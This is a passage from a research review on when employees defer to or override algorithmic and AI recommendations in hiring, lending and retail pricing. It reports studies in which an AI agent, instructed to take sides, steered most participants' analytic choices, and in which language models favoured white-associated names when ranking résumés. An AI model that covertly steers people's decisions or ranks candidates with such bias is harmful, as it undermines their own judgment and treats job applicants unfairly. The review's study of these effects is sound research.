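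Some of them may have found the agent's arguments convincing, and others may simply have gone along. Being persuaded by a good argument is not a failing, but the trial doesn't show which happened, and a firm couldn't tell from the answers either. If a bank asked its loan officers to explain each decision in writing, it could receive thoughtful explanations that the software had supplied. Turner similarly concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully reveal its influence.

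An older experiment on property prices found the same gap between what influenced people's judgments and what they said had influenced them. According to The Transmitter, researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated asking prices. The agents had an average of seven to nine years of experience, but the asking price swayed their valuations as much as it swayed those of undergraduates. The students admitted that it had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and pointed to the property's features and the neighbourhood.

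### How far the Anthropic result carries

The trial's most important limit is that the researchers told the agent to take sides. An ordinary agent might present both options more evenly, in which case 86 percent overstates its influence. But it would not be neutral, since the agent in the accompanying simulations chose consistently without being told to take sides.

The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and the data were synthetic. Nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. None of them could have known, for example, that hail had destroyed the harvest on the cooperative's largest farm. An agronomist who had worked there for ten years might have resisted the AI's advice more. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the protection against adjusting the plan to fit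 the results. The 72-point effect is too large for this to explain, but the weaker results deserve more caution.

The choices had no right answer, so following the agent was not an error, and the trial cannot show how often people catch an agent's mistakes. It measures who made the decision, which is a question of real authority. Herdagdelen and colleagues want ways to measure deferral and to help experts notice it. According to KIberblick, they advise organisations to settle in advance which decisions need a person's own judgment and to set aside time for them.

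### Biased advice in hiring

Hiring experiments are closer to a recruiter's daily work, and they include advice that is wrong by the firm's own standards. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 high- and low-status occupations. They controlled the quality of the résumés, which belonged to white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Some participants worked alone, and others received recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased towards one group.

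In *No Thoughts Just AI*, people who worked alone or with a neutral AI chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates, as HR Dive reports. With a moderately biased AI, their choices matched its preferences, whether it favoured white or non-white candidates. With a severely biased AI, their choices were only slightly less biased than its recommendations. In the most extreme conditions, they chose the favoured group up to 90 percent of the time. The paper raises the possibility that people fail to correct a biased AI because they share its bias, but the equal rates without biased advice suggest another explanation.

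The simulated AI's bias was plausible. In an earlier study, summarised by the University of Washington, three large language models ranked résumés that differed in the names at the top. The models favoured names associated with white people 85 percent of the time and names associated with women 11 percent of the time. They never favoured a name associated with Black men over one associated with white men. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently, but the hiring experiment examines how people respond to such a bias when it is present.

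Reviewers understandably miss this bias, because a single case rarely contains enough information to reveal it. Suppose each vacancy has two equally good finalists, one white and one not, and the AI recommends the white finalist 70 percent of the time. A recruiter who fills ten posts a year will see about seven such recommendations. A fair system would produce seven or more in about 17 percent of years, so she has little reason to suspect bias. Over 100 vacancies, the chance that a fair system would recommend the white finalist 70 or more times is only about 4 in 100,000. The model owner or the head of HR can see these totals, but the individual recruiter usually can't.

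She can refuse any single recommendation, but she has no particular reason to refuse this one, because either candidate could do the job. She lacks information rather than standing or incentive, and a stronger right to refuse would not give her that information.

Wilson and colleagues also found that participants who thought the AI's recommendations poor or unimportant could still be swayed by them in some circumstances. When participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status, they became up to 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about who holds which job. Such a test might briefly make a recruiter more careful, but the experiment does not show whether the effect would last through six months of daily use.

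Two of the researchers see the result as a problem of autonomy as well as discrimination, and argue in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) that the two harms can reinforce each other and that regulation has neglected the threat to autonomy. The experiment supports them in one respect, because people who would have treated the groups equally made choices they would not have made alone. But the participants were recruited online and had no vacancy to fill. A recruiter who will work beside the new colleague, or whose employer tracks whom she hires, may read the résumés more carefully.

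### Loan specialists who saw less of the score

In an experiment reported in *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025), loan specialists gave a good model too little weight, whereas people making hiring decisions had followed the AI when they should not have. The 150 participants were professional loan officers, underwriters and loan processors. They read simplified versions of real applications, approved the loans they expected the borrower to repay on time, and earned a bonus of $0.10 for each correct decision.

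Dreyfuss and Hoong trained an AI model on repayment data from the lender Home Credit and randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the screen. One version gave no AI advice, and another gave the model's exact score. The other three showed the specialist only whether the score was above a threshold of 30, 50 or 70 percent, depending on the version. They call this coarsening because it makes the signal less detailed.

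Withholding information can improve decisions because people often misjudge what a score means. A rougher signal can help by grouping cases they would get wrong with cases they would get right. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 55 percent chance of repaying. If a right approval and a right refusal count equally, the specialist should approve, but a cautious specialist may see 55 percent as too low and decline. If the screen shows only "above 50 percent", she can't tell this applicant from one at 90 percent, and she will probably approve both.

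In the paper's theory, the approximately optimal threshold is the score at which someone with only the AI's signal would switch from declining to approving. That score was 50 percent here. The 30 and 70 percent versions tested whether any simple signal would work.

Specialists who saw the 50 percent signal made the most accurate decisions. They were right 4 percentage points more often than those who saw the exact score, and 6 points more often than those who had no AI. They also decided about 7 percent faster than the group with the exact score. Given a choice, over half of participants preferred a yes-or-no signal or no AI at all to the exact score. Those who chose the yes-or-no signal were willing to give up more than a third of their bonus per case to get it.

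The specialists in this experiment had no private information, and their own reading of an application did not help predict repayment once the model's score was known. The best policy was therefore to always follow the model at the 50 percent line, and overrides lowered accuracy on average. Following the model would have been about 10 points more accurate than the exact-score group's decisions. The 4-point gain closed 40 percent of that gap, which left the best group of specialists about 6 points less accurate than the model alone.

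Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that this situation is becoming more common, since lenders' models now use hundreds of variables. The argument can fail in cases like the bakery's, where none of those variables may record that the city had closed the road. When a reviewer does know something relevant, a yes-or-no signal leaves out what she needs to use that knowledge.

Suppose the roadworks raise the odds of repayment to four times the model's estimate. If the model puts the bakery's chance of repaying at 40 percent, the corrected chance is about 73 percent and the officer should approve the loan. If the model puts it at 10 percent, the corrected chance is about 31 percent and she should still decline. She can tell these cases apart if she sees the exact score, but not if she sees only "below 50 percent". She must then either ignore what she knows about the roadworks or approve some loans that she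 should decline even after taking them into account.

A bank could reasonably show staff the coarse signal where they see only the file, and the full score where they also know the customer. It would have to find out which staff know something useful, and the staff's own opinion of this may be unreliable. In the experiment, people who thought they had less insight than the AI were less accurate without it but responded more to its advice. Specialists with less experience also did worse alone and gained more from the AI. Men and women performed about equally without the AI, but men gained nearly four times as much from it because they were more willing to rely on its advice.

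Because of such differences, Dreyfuss and Hoong also used each specialist's past decisions to estimate the best threshold for that person. Under their model, about 45 percent of specialists would get a threshold other than 50 percent, and accuracy would rise by a predicted 2.5 points. Whoever sets the thresholds would also gain considerable influence over each specialist's decisions, although every specialist would keep the formal right to approve or decline.

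### Expertise and checking

Assigning skilled people to review AI output may not supply the information that reviewers lack. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using the same AI agent to take a data-science test that a large American company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Participants with more expertise more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, and they finished less of the test as a result.

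The study was small and did not randomly assign expertise or delegation, so people who delegated heavily may have differed in other ways. Even so, an employer who counts finished tasks would probably rate the careful experts below colleagues whose work was wrong. If bonuses or promotions depend on that rating, the experts have a reason to check less.

Skilled people can also do worse with a tool's advice. The Transmitter describes a test in which 50 professional readers of mammograms judged cases with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software. Six people are too few to establish a general rule, and this kind of software predates current AI systems. But a reader who is better than her tool has more to lose from following it, so it is worth measuring how many cancers she detects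 without it.

### The effect of a right to adjust

A few experiments have directly varied people's authority to change a model's recommendations. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) had participants forecast students' test scores and let them choose whether to use a statistical model. People were much more willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and the size of the allowed adjustment made little difference.

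This finding is useful to a firm with a good model and suspicious staff. A store manager who is allowed to change prices by 2 percent might accept a pricing system that she would otherwise fight. But the finding also gives firms a reason to grant override rights too small to stop a serious error. If the system prices a $40 jacket at $4, the manager can raise the price only to $4.08. Her acceptance of the system would show that she valued having a say, but not that she had enough say to correct such an error.

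In the Anthropic trial and the hiring experiment, participants could have rejected every recommendation, but most followed advice that a coin flip or a built-in bias had determined. Authority to overrule advice is therefore not enough either, because it matters only once a reviewer has noticed a problem with the advice.

### Effort and blame

People can put less effort into checking advice when the advice is better. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), with 181 professional recruiters who each reviewed 44 résumés. He randomly varied whether they received algorithmic recommendations and how accurate these were. Recruiters with the more accurate AI judged applications less accurately than those with the less accurate AI. The recruiters with the less accurate AI spent more time on each résumé, were less likely to pick the recommended candidate automatically,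 and got better at working with the AI over time.

The result fits the prediction of Athey and colleagues that people work less as the AI improves. The experiment predates recruiters' access to large language models, and a sufficiently accurate AI would make up for any loss of attention. Still, the effect had been only a theoretical possibility, and after this experiment a firm can expect to see it in its own staff, especially as it came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

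Experiments on blame test a different part of the incentive, the penalty for rejecting AI advice, which helps determine how sure a reviewer must be before she overrides it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories about a doctor who received advice from an AI. The AI recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The patient was harmed in every story, and participants judged the doctor's liability much as a jury would.

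Doctors who accepted the AI's advice to give standard treatment faced less risk of liability than doctors who rejected it. Doctors who rejected its advice to give unusual treatment, and gave the standard treatment instead, got no similar protection, even though they had done what most doctors would do.

A loan officer may face a similar imbalance if her superiors think like these participants. Few people would fault her for declining the bakery's application, since that is both the model's recommendation and the cautious choice. If she approves the loan and the bakery fails, she has gone against both the model and caution. The experiment can't show how large the penalty would be, because its participants judged a stranger in a short story, whereas a branch manager knows the officer and her record and may have told her to bring in more small businesses.

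Payments in an experiment are a weak substitute for workplace pressures. In the loan experiment, a wrong approval and a wrong refusal each cost the specialist 10 cents, so she had no reason to favour either mistake. She also had no form to fill in when she disagreed with the AI. A bank that adopted the 50 percent signal because of that experiment would be using it where one of the two mistakes may hurt an officer far more than the other.

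Experimental tasks are also short. An hour with an agent is too little time for an analyst to lose skills through lack of practice, learn from experience which of its suggestions tend to fail, or become known as the person who always argues with the system. These pressures could make people in firms refuse less often than people in experiments do. But employees also know their customers, suppliers and colleagues, and may care about what happens to them, which could make them refuse more often and with better reason. To learn which effect is larger, researchers have to run trials inside working firms, where a store manager's override changes a real price and she has to answer to the regional office afterwards.

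## Field experiments on overrides in pricing and lending

A firm can measure what its employees' overrides are worth by randomly choosing which ones to carry out and comparing the profits. Two retailers have done this with stock and prices. In other trials, researchers let a random half of lenders change a system's output, or showed salespeople a recommended price for only some orders. The systems forecast demand, suggested prices or scored borrowers, and most of them were in use by 2020.

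### Overrides carried out or ignored at random

An American car parts retailer built a tool that flags slow-selling products so that stores can take them off the shelf. It forecasts demand for each product in each store from local car registrations, the weather and past sales. The company's buyers could keep a product that the tool had flagged, and they did so more than half the time, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

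*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a 12-month trial at a retailer that wanted to know whether its merchants overrode recommendations out of pride or because they were well informed. Some stores followed the merchants' overrides, and a random selection of others ignored them. The trial covered more than 30,000 products. The overrides lowered profit by 5.77 percent.

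But the overrides raised profit by more than 23 percent on products that were new to the market. The overall result was negative because most car parts are mature or in decline, and merchants lost money by overriding on those. If new products had accounted for a tenth of profit, the overrides would have reduced profit on everything else by about 9 percent.

The merchants probably did better with new parts because they could ask suppliers about them. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually has it repaired at a dealership, so an independent retailer has almost no sales history for that car's parts. The dealers buy from manufacturers such as Bosch, whose staff can see which parts are selling. In interviews, the researchers learned that merchants and suppliers constantly exchange this information. Once a part has been on the shelves for years, the retailer's own data include most of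 what a supplier could tell the merchant.

The retailer could therefore let merchants overrule the tool on new products but follow the tool on old ones. George Mason University suggests a similar division, in which merchants choose the products and the algorithm sets how much of each goes to each store. The retailer could not have identified either solution from the override rate alone.

Zalando, a large European online fashion shop, ran two pricing trials. Its algorithm forecasts weekly demand at 15 discount levels and sets a discount of between 0 and 70 percent for each product in each country. This price takes effect by default. Category managers, whose category can be as narrow as men's outdoor sportswear, can propose a deeper discount but not a higher price. Pricing managers approve or reject the proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check only whether the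 overall discount fits the limits for their country.

In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) blocked Zalando category managers' price overrides for randomly chosen groups of products. To limit the risk to the business, the first trial covered only the half of overrides that Zalando's software ranked as worst, based on the profit margins it predicted at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. The trial lasted 15 days and involved about 32,000 products in 12 countries. The category managers did not know about it.

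Blocking these overrides raised prices by about 30 percent and cut sales by 65 percent, yet profit rose by 237 percent. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because one half of these products made a loss on average under the managers' discounts. Profit clearly rose, though, which confirms that the software could identify a group of overrides that were bad for the firm.

The second trial covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every override. Managers had changed the price of about 7 percent of the items. On those items, blocking cut revenue by 38 percent and profit by an estimated 13 percent, although the fall in profit could be due to chance. The effect again varied among overrides. Blocking those that the software had ranked in the better half reduced profit by 32 percent, while blocking those in the worse half raised it by about 10 percent, though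 the increase was not statistically significant.

Huelden and colleagues blame much of the damage on uniform discounts. A category manager proposes one discount for a product in all countries, while the algorithm sets a separate one for each country. Suppose a raincoat sells badly in Spain and well in Sweden. The algorithm can cut the price in Spain alone, but a manager who notices the weak Spanish sales cuts it in both countries. An average category contains about 39,000 products, too many for anyone to set 25 national prices for each.

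The profitable overrides may have depended on managers' authority rather than on private information. Zalando limits how far the algorithm can move a price in one week and how deep its discounts can go, to protect itself against faulty forecasts. Managers can exceed these limits and so take risks that the firm does not trust the software to take alone. Huelden and colleagues believe that the best overrides occurred when the algorithm's forecast supported a bigger discount than its limits allowed, and a manager who knew the product was willing to make it.

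Zalando could use the ranking to block bad overrides automatically, as Huelden and colleagues suggest. But the ranking relies on the same kind of forecast that the manager disputes. If she knows that a style of boot has just gone out of fashion, the software may still predict strong sales at full price and rank her discount low. A sensible firm would let her appeal against the block, or let through a random share of low-ranked overrides to check whether they still lose money.

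The two-week trial was also short for fashion retail. When blocking an override cuts sales by more than half, unsold coats stay in the warehouse, and Zalando may have to sell them later at a larger discount. Managers told the researchers that they often lower a price because they expect to have too much stock left. A trial lasting a whole season would be a fairer test of their decisions.

### Local knowledge in pharmacies and aluminium sales

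Store managers are a natural choice to set local prices because they meet the customers and know the competing shops nearby. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* (2024) describes a pharmacy chain in China whose headquarters had used statistical tools to set uniform prices. In September 2018, the chain let the managers of ten stores choose the prices of 48 non-prescription drugs, within a minimum and a maximum for each.

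The managers changed little for two months, then began to raise the prices of the more expensive drugs. In the third and fourth months, prices were 5.7 percent higher on average, sales were 7.5 percent lower and revenue had fallen significantly. The losses were largest among less experienced managers and in stores with few competitors nearby, while experienced managers caused no significant loss.

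These managers had the right to change prices, knew their neighbourhoods and earned a commission on their store's revenue. They still reduced that revenue by raising prices, apparently because they paid attention to the price on the label and underestimated how many customers a higher price would drive away. In follow-up laboratory experiments, people also raised prices, and they raised them more if they had to click a button to see information about demand. Repeated decisions with immediate feedback reduced the error.

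The result looks worse for revenue than for profit. Suppose a drug costs the store $6 and sells for $10, and the store sells 1,000 boxes. With a price 5.7 percent higher and sales 7.5 percent lower, revenue falls from $10,000 to about $9,780, but gross profit rises from $4,000 to about $4,230. A chain that wants a reputation for low prices may still dislike that trade-off. The evidence is also weaker than at the car-parts retailer, because the 48 drugs are compared with similar drugs in the same ten stores, and the chain did not assign stores at random.

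An American aluminium retailer gave its salespeople pricing advice drawn from their own past decisions. The firm sells thousands of products to small manufacturers and has no price list, so its salespeople set a price for each request. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer built a separate statistical model of each of the 17 salespeople, using prices from January 2016 to April 2017, about 8,000 decisions per person. Each model estimated how much weight its salesperson gave to the cost of the metal, the size of the order, the customer and other recorded facts. It was built to predict the price that person would normally charge, rather than to find the best price.

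Over eight working days, the researchers randomly assigned about 60 percent of 2,075 quotes to receive a recommendation. The salesperson first entered her own price and then received an email with the model's price beside it. She could accept the model's price, keep hers or enter a third. For the other quotes, she received a similar email without the model's price, so that any benefit from looking at a quote twice would appear in both groups.

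The recommendations raised profit by $10.95 per product line, or 11 percent, even though the salespeople moved towards the model's price on only about 19 percent of quotes. The model had less information than the salespeople, who could hear when a customer was in a hurry. But it priced consistently, whereas a person may charge too little after a bad morning or give too much weight to something the customer said on the phone.

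The size of the gain should be treated with caution. If it came only from the quotes on which the salespeople followed the advice, those quotes would have had to earn about $56 more per line, on an average profit of about $100. That is a large gain from correcting a price, and over only eight days, chance could have affected the result considerably.

Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer then simulated removing the salespeople's final say. Using the model's price for every quote gave 4.9 percent more profit than the salespeople's own prices. Profit was 7.8 percent higher than under the salespeople's prices when a second program assigned each quote to either the model or the salesperson, with complicated orders, such as those with several items or metal that needed cutting, going to the salesperson. These figures are weaker evidence than the trial because they depend on an estimate of how customers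 would have responded to prices they never saw. They suggest that salespeople can be worth keeping for some quotes even if a model that imitates them does better on most.

### Correcting a credit score

Lending offers a more direct test of whether a right to adjust the system helps. Companies often lend to business customers by letting them pay for goods later. Credit2B, an American credit-information platform, gives these sellers a score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. Since 2017, a neural network has produced the score by estimating whether the customer will pay on time.

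For *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta added a slider to the platform so that users could raise or lower the recommended limit. On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of 428 lenders received the slider, with instructions to use it for their "expertise and private information". The other half kept the old screen. Neither group knew it was in an experiment.

The slider mattered because it let lenders change the figure in the Credit2B report itself. Many lenders had to attach this report before their own firm would approve a customer's credit. Some had to follow its recommendation strictly, while others could depart from it a little or with a senior manager's consent. Once a lender moved the slider, the report supported her decision instead of hindering it. Lenders with the slider increased their departures from the original recommendation by 18 percent more than lenders without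 it. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and did not lend more in total.

Their customers' late payments then fell by 13 percent more than those in the other group, and the customers' scores from Experian, a separate credit agency, also improved more. The gain came from private companies that had no social media accounts. For public companies, and for private ones with a page on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter, lenders with the slider did no better than those without it. The model apparently used public information well, and the lenders' personal contacts helped mainly where there was none.

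The slider led to worse payment where many lenders competed for the same customer. Lenders may have accepted this deliberately, because a customer who pays late may still be worth keeping if it buys a lot. Sales orders grew by 68 percent more for lenders with the slider than for the others. The model predicts only late payment, so a generous limit for a slow-paying but valuable customer looks like a mistake when judged against its predictions. Costello and colleagues could not check whether lenders made this trade-off for individual customers, because their sales figures covered each lender as a whole.

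The follow-up lasted only two months, which is long enough to observe late payments but not how a loan portfolio fares in a recession. The researchers did not preregister which groups of borrowers they would compare, although they argue that earlier theory guided their choice. They also had to infer slider adjustments from the amounts lent because the platform did not save them. Costello sat on the company's advisory board.

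*The Power of Disagreement* reports another field experiment in lending, on what helps a person disagree with an algorithm at the right moment. Evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw or did not see the reasons for the algorithm's recommendation. The joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone, by an amount that varied across the four conditions.

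In the Arizona State University interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, the researcher Tian Lu explains that the gain came from a small number of corrections because the algorithm was already very accurate. The useful overrides tended to occur when the algorithm's stated reasons contradicted each other. Showing evaluators these reasons hardly changed how often they disagreed with the algorithm, but their disagreements were more often correct. They approved qualified applicants whom the algorithm would have rejected, without approving significantly more borrowers who went on to default.

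Too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse. Suppose the algorithm is right about 90 of 100 applicants. An evaluator who overrides 5 recommendations, 4 of which were wrong, raises the number of correct decisions to 93. A colleague who overrides 30 catches 9 of the 10 errors but also reverses 21 correct recommendations. That leaves 78 correct decisions, 12 fewer than if the bank had followed the algorithm every time.

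Explanations seem most useful to someone who has other facts to compare them with. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a related experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. The combination also reduced gender bias.

### When pay discourages the use of what people know

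As far as the researchers report, the evaluators and lenders in these trials could use their knowledge without losing income. A 2005 pay experiment at a large American bank shows what can happen when using such knowledge reduces income. The experiment involved no AI, but the loan officers had the two kinds of information that matter for overrides. These are hard information, such as a credit score, which fits into a database, and soft information from interviews or visits, which is difficult to enter into one.

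For years the bank had paid its small-business loan officers in New England a fixed salary. In the pilot, about half of them received 80 percent of that salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on the total amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on decision speed. An officer lost the bonus if a later review found poor work in more than 5 percent of her approvals, but repayment did not otherwise affect the score.

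Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, compared loan officers with and without the bonus on more than 30,000 applications. Officers with the bonus made 31 percent more loans, and their loans were 15 percent larger. The bank had hoped they would find new customers, but neither the number nor the quality of applications rose. The officers approved more of the applications they received, and defaults rose by 24 percent.

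The approved loans looked as good on paper as before. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers gave more weight to hard information and overlooked unfavourable soft information. For example, an officer might learn in an interview that a bakery was about to lose its main customer. She had the same knowledge and authority as the year before, but she now had a reason to ignore the news, because refusing the loan would cost her money and inquiring further would slow her down.

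The change also made the bank's credit scores less useful. They predicted default well for loans handled by officers on fixed salaries, but lost their predictive power for loans handled by officers with the bonus. The problem arose with loans larger than those in the bank's past data. Paying officers for volume can therefore impair both their judgment and the model, leaving neither as a reliable check on the other.

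Assignment depended on which of two old personnel systems, left over from a merger, an officer belonged to, so it was not random. The groups had been alike in the year before the pilot, which makes the comparison credible. A firm can learn little from it about how large the effect would be with a modern credit model, but officers would face the same temptation. An officer with a volume bonus gains by accepting a mistaken "approve" and by overriding a correct "decline".

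### A final say that persuades the customer

Reviewers sometimes affect how people respond to a recommendation more than they affect its quality. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering a new product that let customers invest in personal loans. A machine-learning model produced investment advice, and the bank's advisers could change it before it went to customers. The advisers significantly changed the type of advice but left its average quality about the same.

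The researchers then invited branch customers to invest money that the study provided. Each customer made a first decision, received advice and decided again. The researchers randomly assigned customers to receive advice from the AI alone, from a banker working with the AI, or from a banker working with the AI under a label that mentioned only the banker. Customers followed the joint advice more closely than the AI's, especially for risky investments, and earned more as a result. Mentioning the AI in the label made no significant difference.

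A further online experiment suggested that people felt more comfortable because a person was involved, not because they thought the banker had improved the advice. This helps when the advice is good and customers would otherwise ignore it. But a banker's approval would make bad advice just as appealing, and customers could not tell that it had added nothing to the accuracy. The trial randomised what customers received and did not test whether bankers would catch a faulty model.

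### The best evidence for each side

Firms that want to limit discretion can cite a trial in American car lending. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied 140,000 applications that a lender had randomly assigned to human or algorithmic underwriting. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit. They carried higher interest rates but had a 6.8 percent lower default rate.

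The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, human performance fell sharply while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable. This raises doubts about the common policy of automating easy cases and sending hard ones to a person. The gap between human and algorithm performance was also wider at points in the underwriting rules where an employee's interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

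The trial compared people with an algorithm but did not test letting a person see the algorithm's decision and overrule it, so a few well-chosen overrides might have raised profit further. An algorithm trained on ordinary years may also stop outperforming people when conditions change suddenly, as they did in the 2020 pandemic.

The best case for keeping discretion comes from the same industry in which merchants' overrides were costly. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, ran a large field experiment at a car-parts chain where merchants could change the demand forecast that goes into an inventory algorithm. Their changes raised profit by an average of 4.92 percent compared with full automation. Because this gain is an average, it does not depend on picking out the products on which people did well.

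In the earlier car-parts trial, merchants overruled the tool's conclusion and kept a product on the shelf, while in the later one they corrected a forecast and the algorithm still set the stock level. A merchant who hears from a supplier that a brake sensor is failing early can raise the forecast without having to judge shelf space in hundreds of stores. This difference may explain why the effects had opposite signs in the two trials, but nobody has randomly assigned merchants to one kind of override or the other.

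Kesavan and colleagues also found that a more accurate forecast does not always mean more profit. Suppose a part earns $80 when it sells and costs $2 a month to keep in stock. The algorithm forecasts no sales in ten stores this month, and the merchant raises the forecast to one in each. Three of the stores sell one. The merchant's forecast is wrong in seven stores and the algorithm's in only three, but her change earns $240 for $20 in storage costs. If the firm judged her by forecast accuracy, it would take away her right to override the algorithm, even though her override was profitable.

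### What separates the trials

The trials do not agree on whether discretion raises or lowers profit, and they do not all measure profit.

| Setting | Discretion compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car parts: removing products | Following the tool | Profit 5.77% lower |
| Car parts: changing forecasts | Full automation | Profit 4.92% higher |
| Zalando: all overrides | Blocking them | No clear difference in profit |
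| Pharmacy prices | Prices from headquarters | Revenue lower |
| Trade credit with a slider | The same score without a slider | Fewer late payments |
| Loan evaluators with an algorithm | Either one alone | Better decisions |
| Car loans by human underwriters | An algorithm | Profit lower |

Private information explains more of this pattern than anything else. Merchants did well with new parts, and lenders did well with companies that had no public information. Difficulty is a poorer guide to which decisions people should make. Salespeople did better than the algorithm on complex aluminium orders, but the algorithm did better on complex car loans. A complicated order usually involves a conversation in which the salesperson learns something that is not in the database. A complicated car loan may just have more figures to weigh, which software does well. Before a firm reserves hard cases for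 people, it should check whether they will have relevant information that the software lacks.

Experience helped where the reviewer could learn from results. An experienced pharmacy manager has seen what happens to sales after a price rise, and in the laboratory experiments, feedback alone could reduce the mistake. But experience does not prevent inattention, and in Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters, mainly the experienced ones did worse with a more accurate AI. The pharmacy managers had their new authority for only four months and barely used it in the first two, so a longer trial might have ended better for them.

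Pay and other private interests can cancel an information advantage. The American bank's officers still met their customers, but acting on what they heard could cost them part of their bonus. Non-randomised evidence from a lender that uses AI recommendations for small-business loans fits this reading. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that loan officers there added more profit when they used more soft information, and less when their interests diverged from the lender's.

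The trials in which people did well also tended to make them selective about overrides. Contradictory reasons alerted the loan evaluators to possible errors, and the lenders with the slider had to offset each increase with a cut elsewhere because their total credit was limited. The car-parts merchants had neither, and they rejected more than half of the tool's suggestions. Limiting the number of overrides might therefore improve them, but it could also stop a reviewer who finds ten real errors in one week from correcting them all. None of these trials tested such a limit.

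A firm cannot permanently settle when to allow overrides, because the reviewer's advantage shrinks whenever the system gains access to what she knows. Credit2B's model already did as well as the lenders for companies with a social media page. If the car-parts retailer persuaded its suppliers to share their sales data, the merchants' 23 percent gain on new products might disappear within a year. The retailer would notice only if it kept ignoring a few of their overrides at random.

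## Override records from stores, lenders and employers

Many firms log what a system recommended and what the employee then decided. These logs can cover millions of decisions over several years, all made by people doing their usual jobs, and they show how often and in what circumstances people refuse a recommendation. They are weaker evidence on whether refusing led to better results, because nobody observes what would have happened if the employee had accepted. Firms could test this by ignoring some overrides at random, but few would do so.

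### Clearance prices at Zara

Pricing managers at the clothing retailer Zara could change any recommended price in their country, and their bonus rose with the revenue they generated. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) covers 374,366 of their decisions from seven clearance sales between winter 2010 and winter 2013.

At Zara, one manager in each country decides every week how far to cut the prices of the season's leftover stock. Similar garments at the same price form a category, which gets a single price that can't go up during the sale. Before Zara had the system, managers compared the remaining stock with current sales to estimate when a category would run out. If that date fell after the end of the sale, they cut the price. They usually aimed to sell at least 90 percent of the stock. They also liked to merge two categories by giving them the same price, because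 this left fewer prices to set.

The clearance pricing system that Zara adopted in 2008 forecasts demand and searches for the prices that bring in the most revenue, even if some clothes remain unsold. Suppose a shop has 100 coats. Selling 80 of them at €50 brings in €4,000, while cutting the price to €35 to sell all 100 brings in €3,500. In a pilot in two countries, the system raised clearance revenue by 5.8 percent.

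After that success, Zara expected managers to follow the recommendations voluntarily. In the winter sale of 2010, many did not:

| Manager's decision | Countries with Zara's own stores | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Managers often cut a price when the system recommended leaving it alone. They overrode the system more often in slow-selling categories. In countries with Zara's own stores, each extra week a category would take to sell out made an override 0.9 percentage points more likely. The system already had the stock and sales figures, so managers who reacted to them were still following their old routine and not adding private information.

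Each additional category in a product group added to managers' workload. It made managers of Zara's own stores 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the system, but franchise managers 1.5 points less likely. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that franchise managers, who worked separately from one another, were more comfortable leaving the extra work to the system. The managers of Zara's own stores all worked at headquarters in Spain and may have felt they had to prove themselves to their colleagues.

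Zara then changed the screen, which had displayed stock and speed of sales most prominently. In summer 2011 it added a revenue score, which compared the sale's takings with the full-price value of the initial stock. This had no clear effect. A year later, it added the manager's score from the same week of the previous year's sale. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points, relative to the change among managers of Zara's own stores. The earlier score gave managers a comparison, so a manager with a score of 43 could see that she was falling behind if she had 47 at the same point last year.

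Zara changed the screen for everyone at once, so comparing the two groups is less reliable than a randomised trial. The rate of following the system rose by 15 points among the franchise managers who had followed it least and fell by 5 among those who had followed it most. Some of this change may be chance, since people with an unusually high or low rate in one season tend to be closer to average in the next.

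Managers who overrode recommendations more often earned less revenue, according to IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations*. This does not prove that the overrides reduced revenue, because a manager whose country was having a bad season might both override more and earn less, but the pilot makes it more likely that many of them did. Zara increased the use of its recommendations without taking away anyone's right to refuse them.

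### Interest rates at car dealerships

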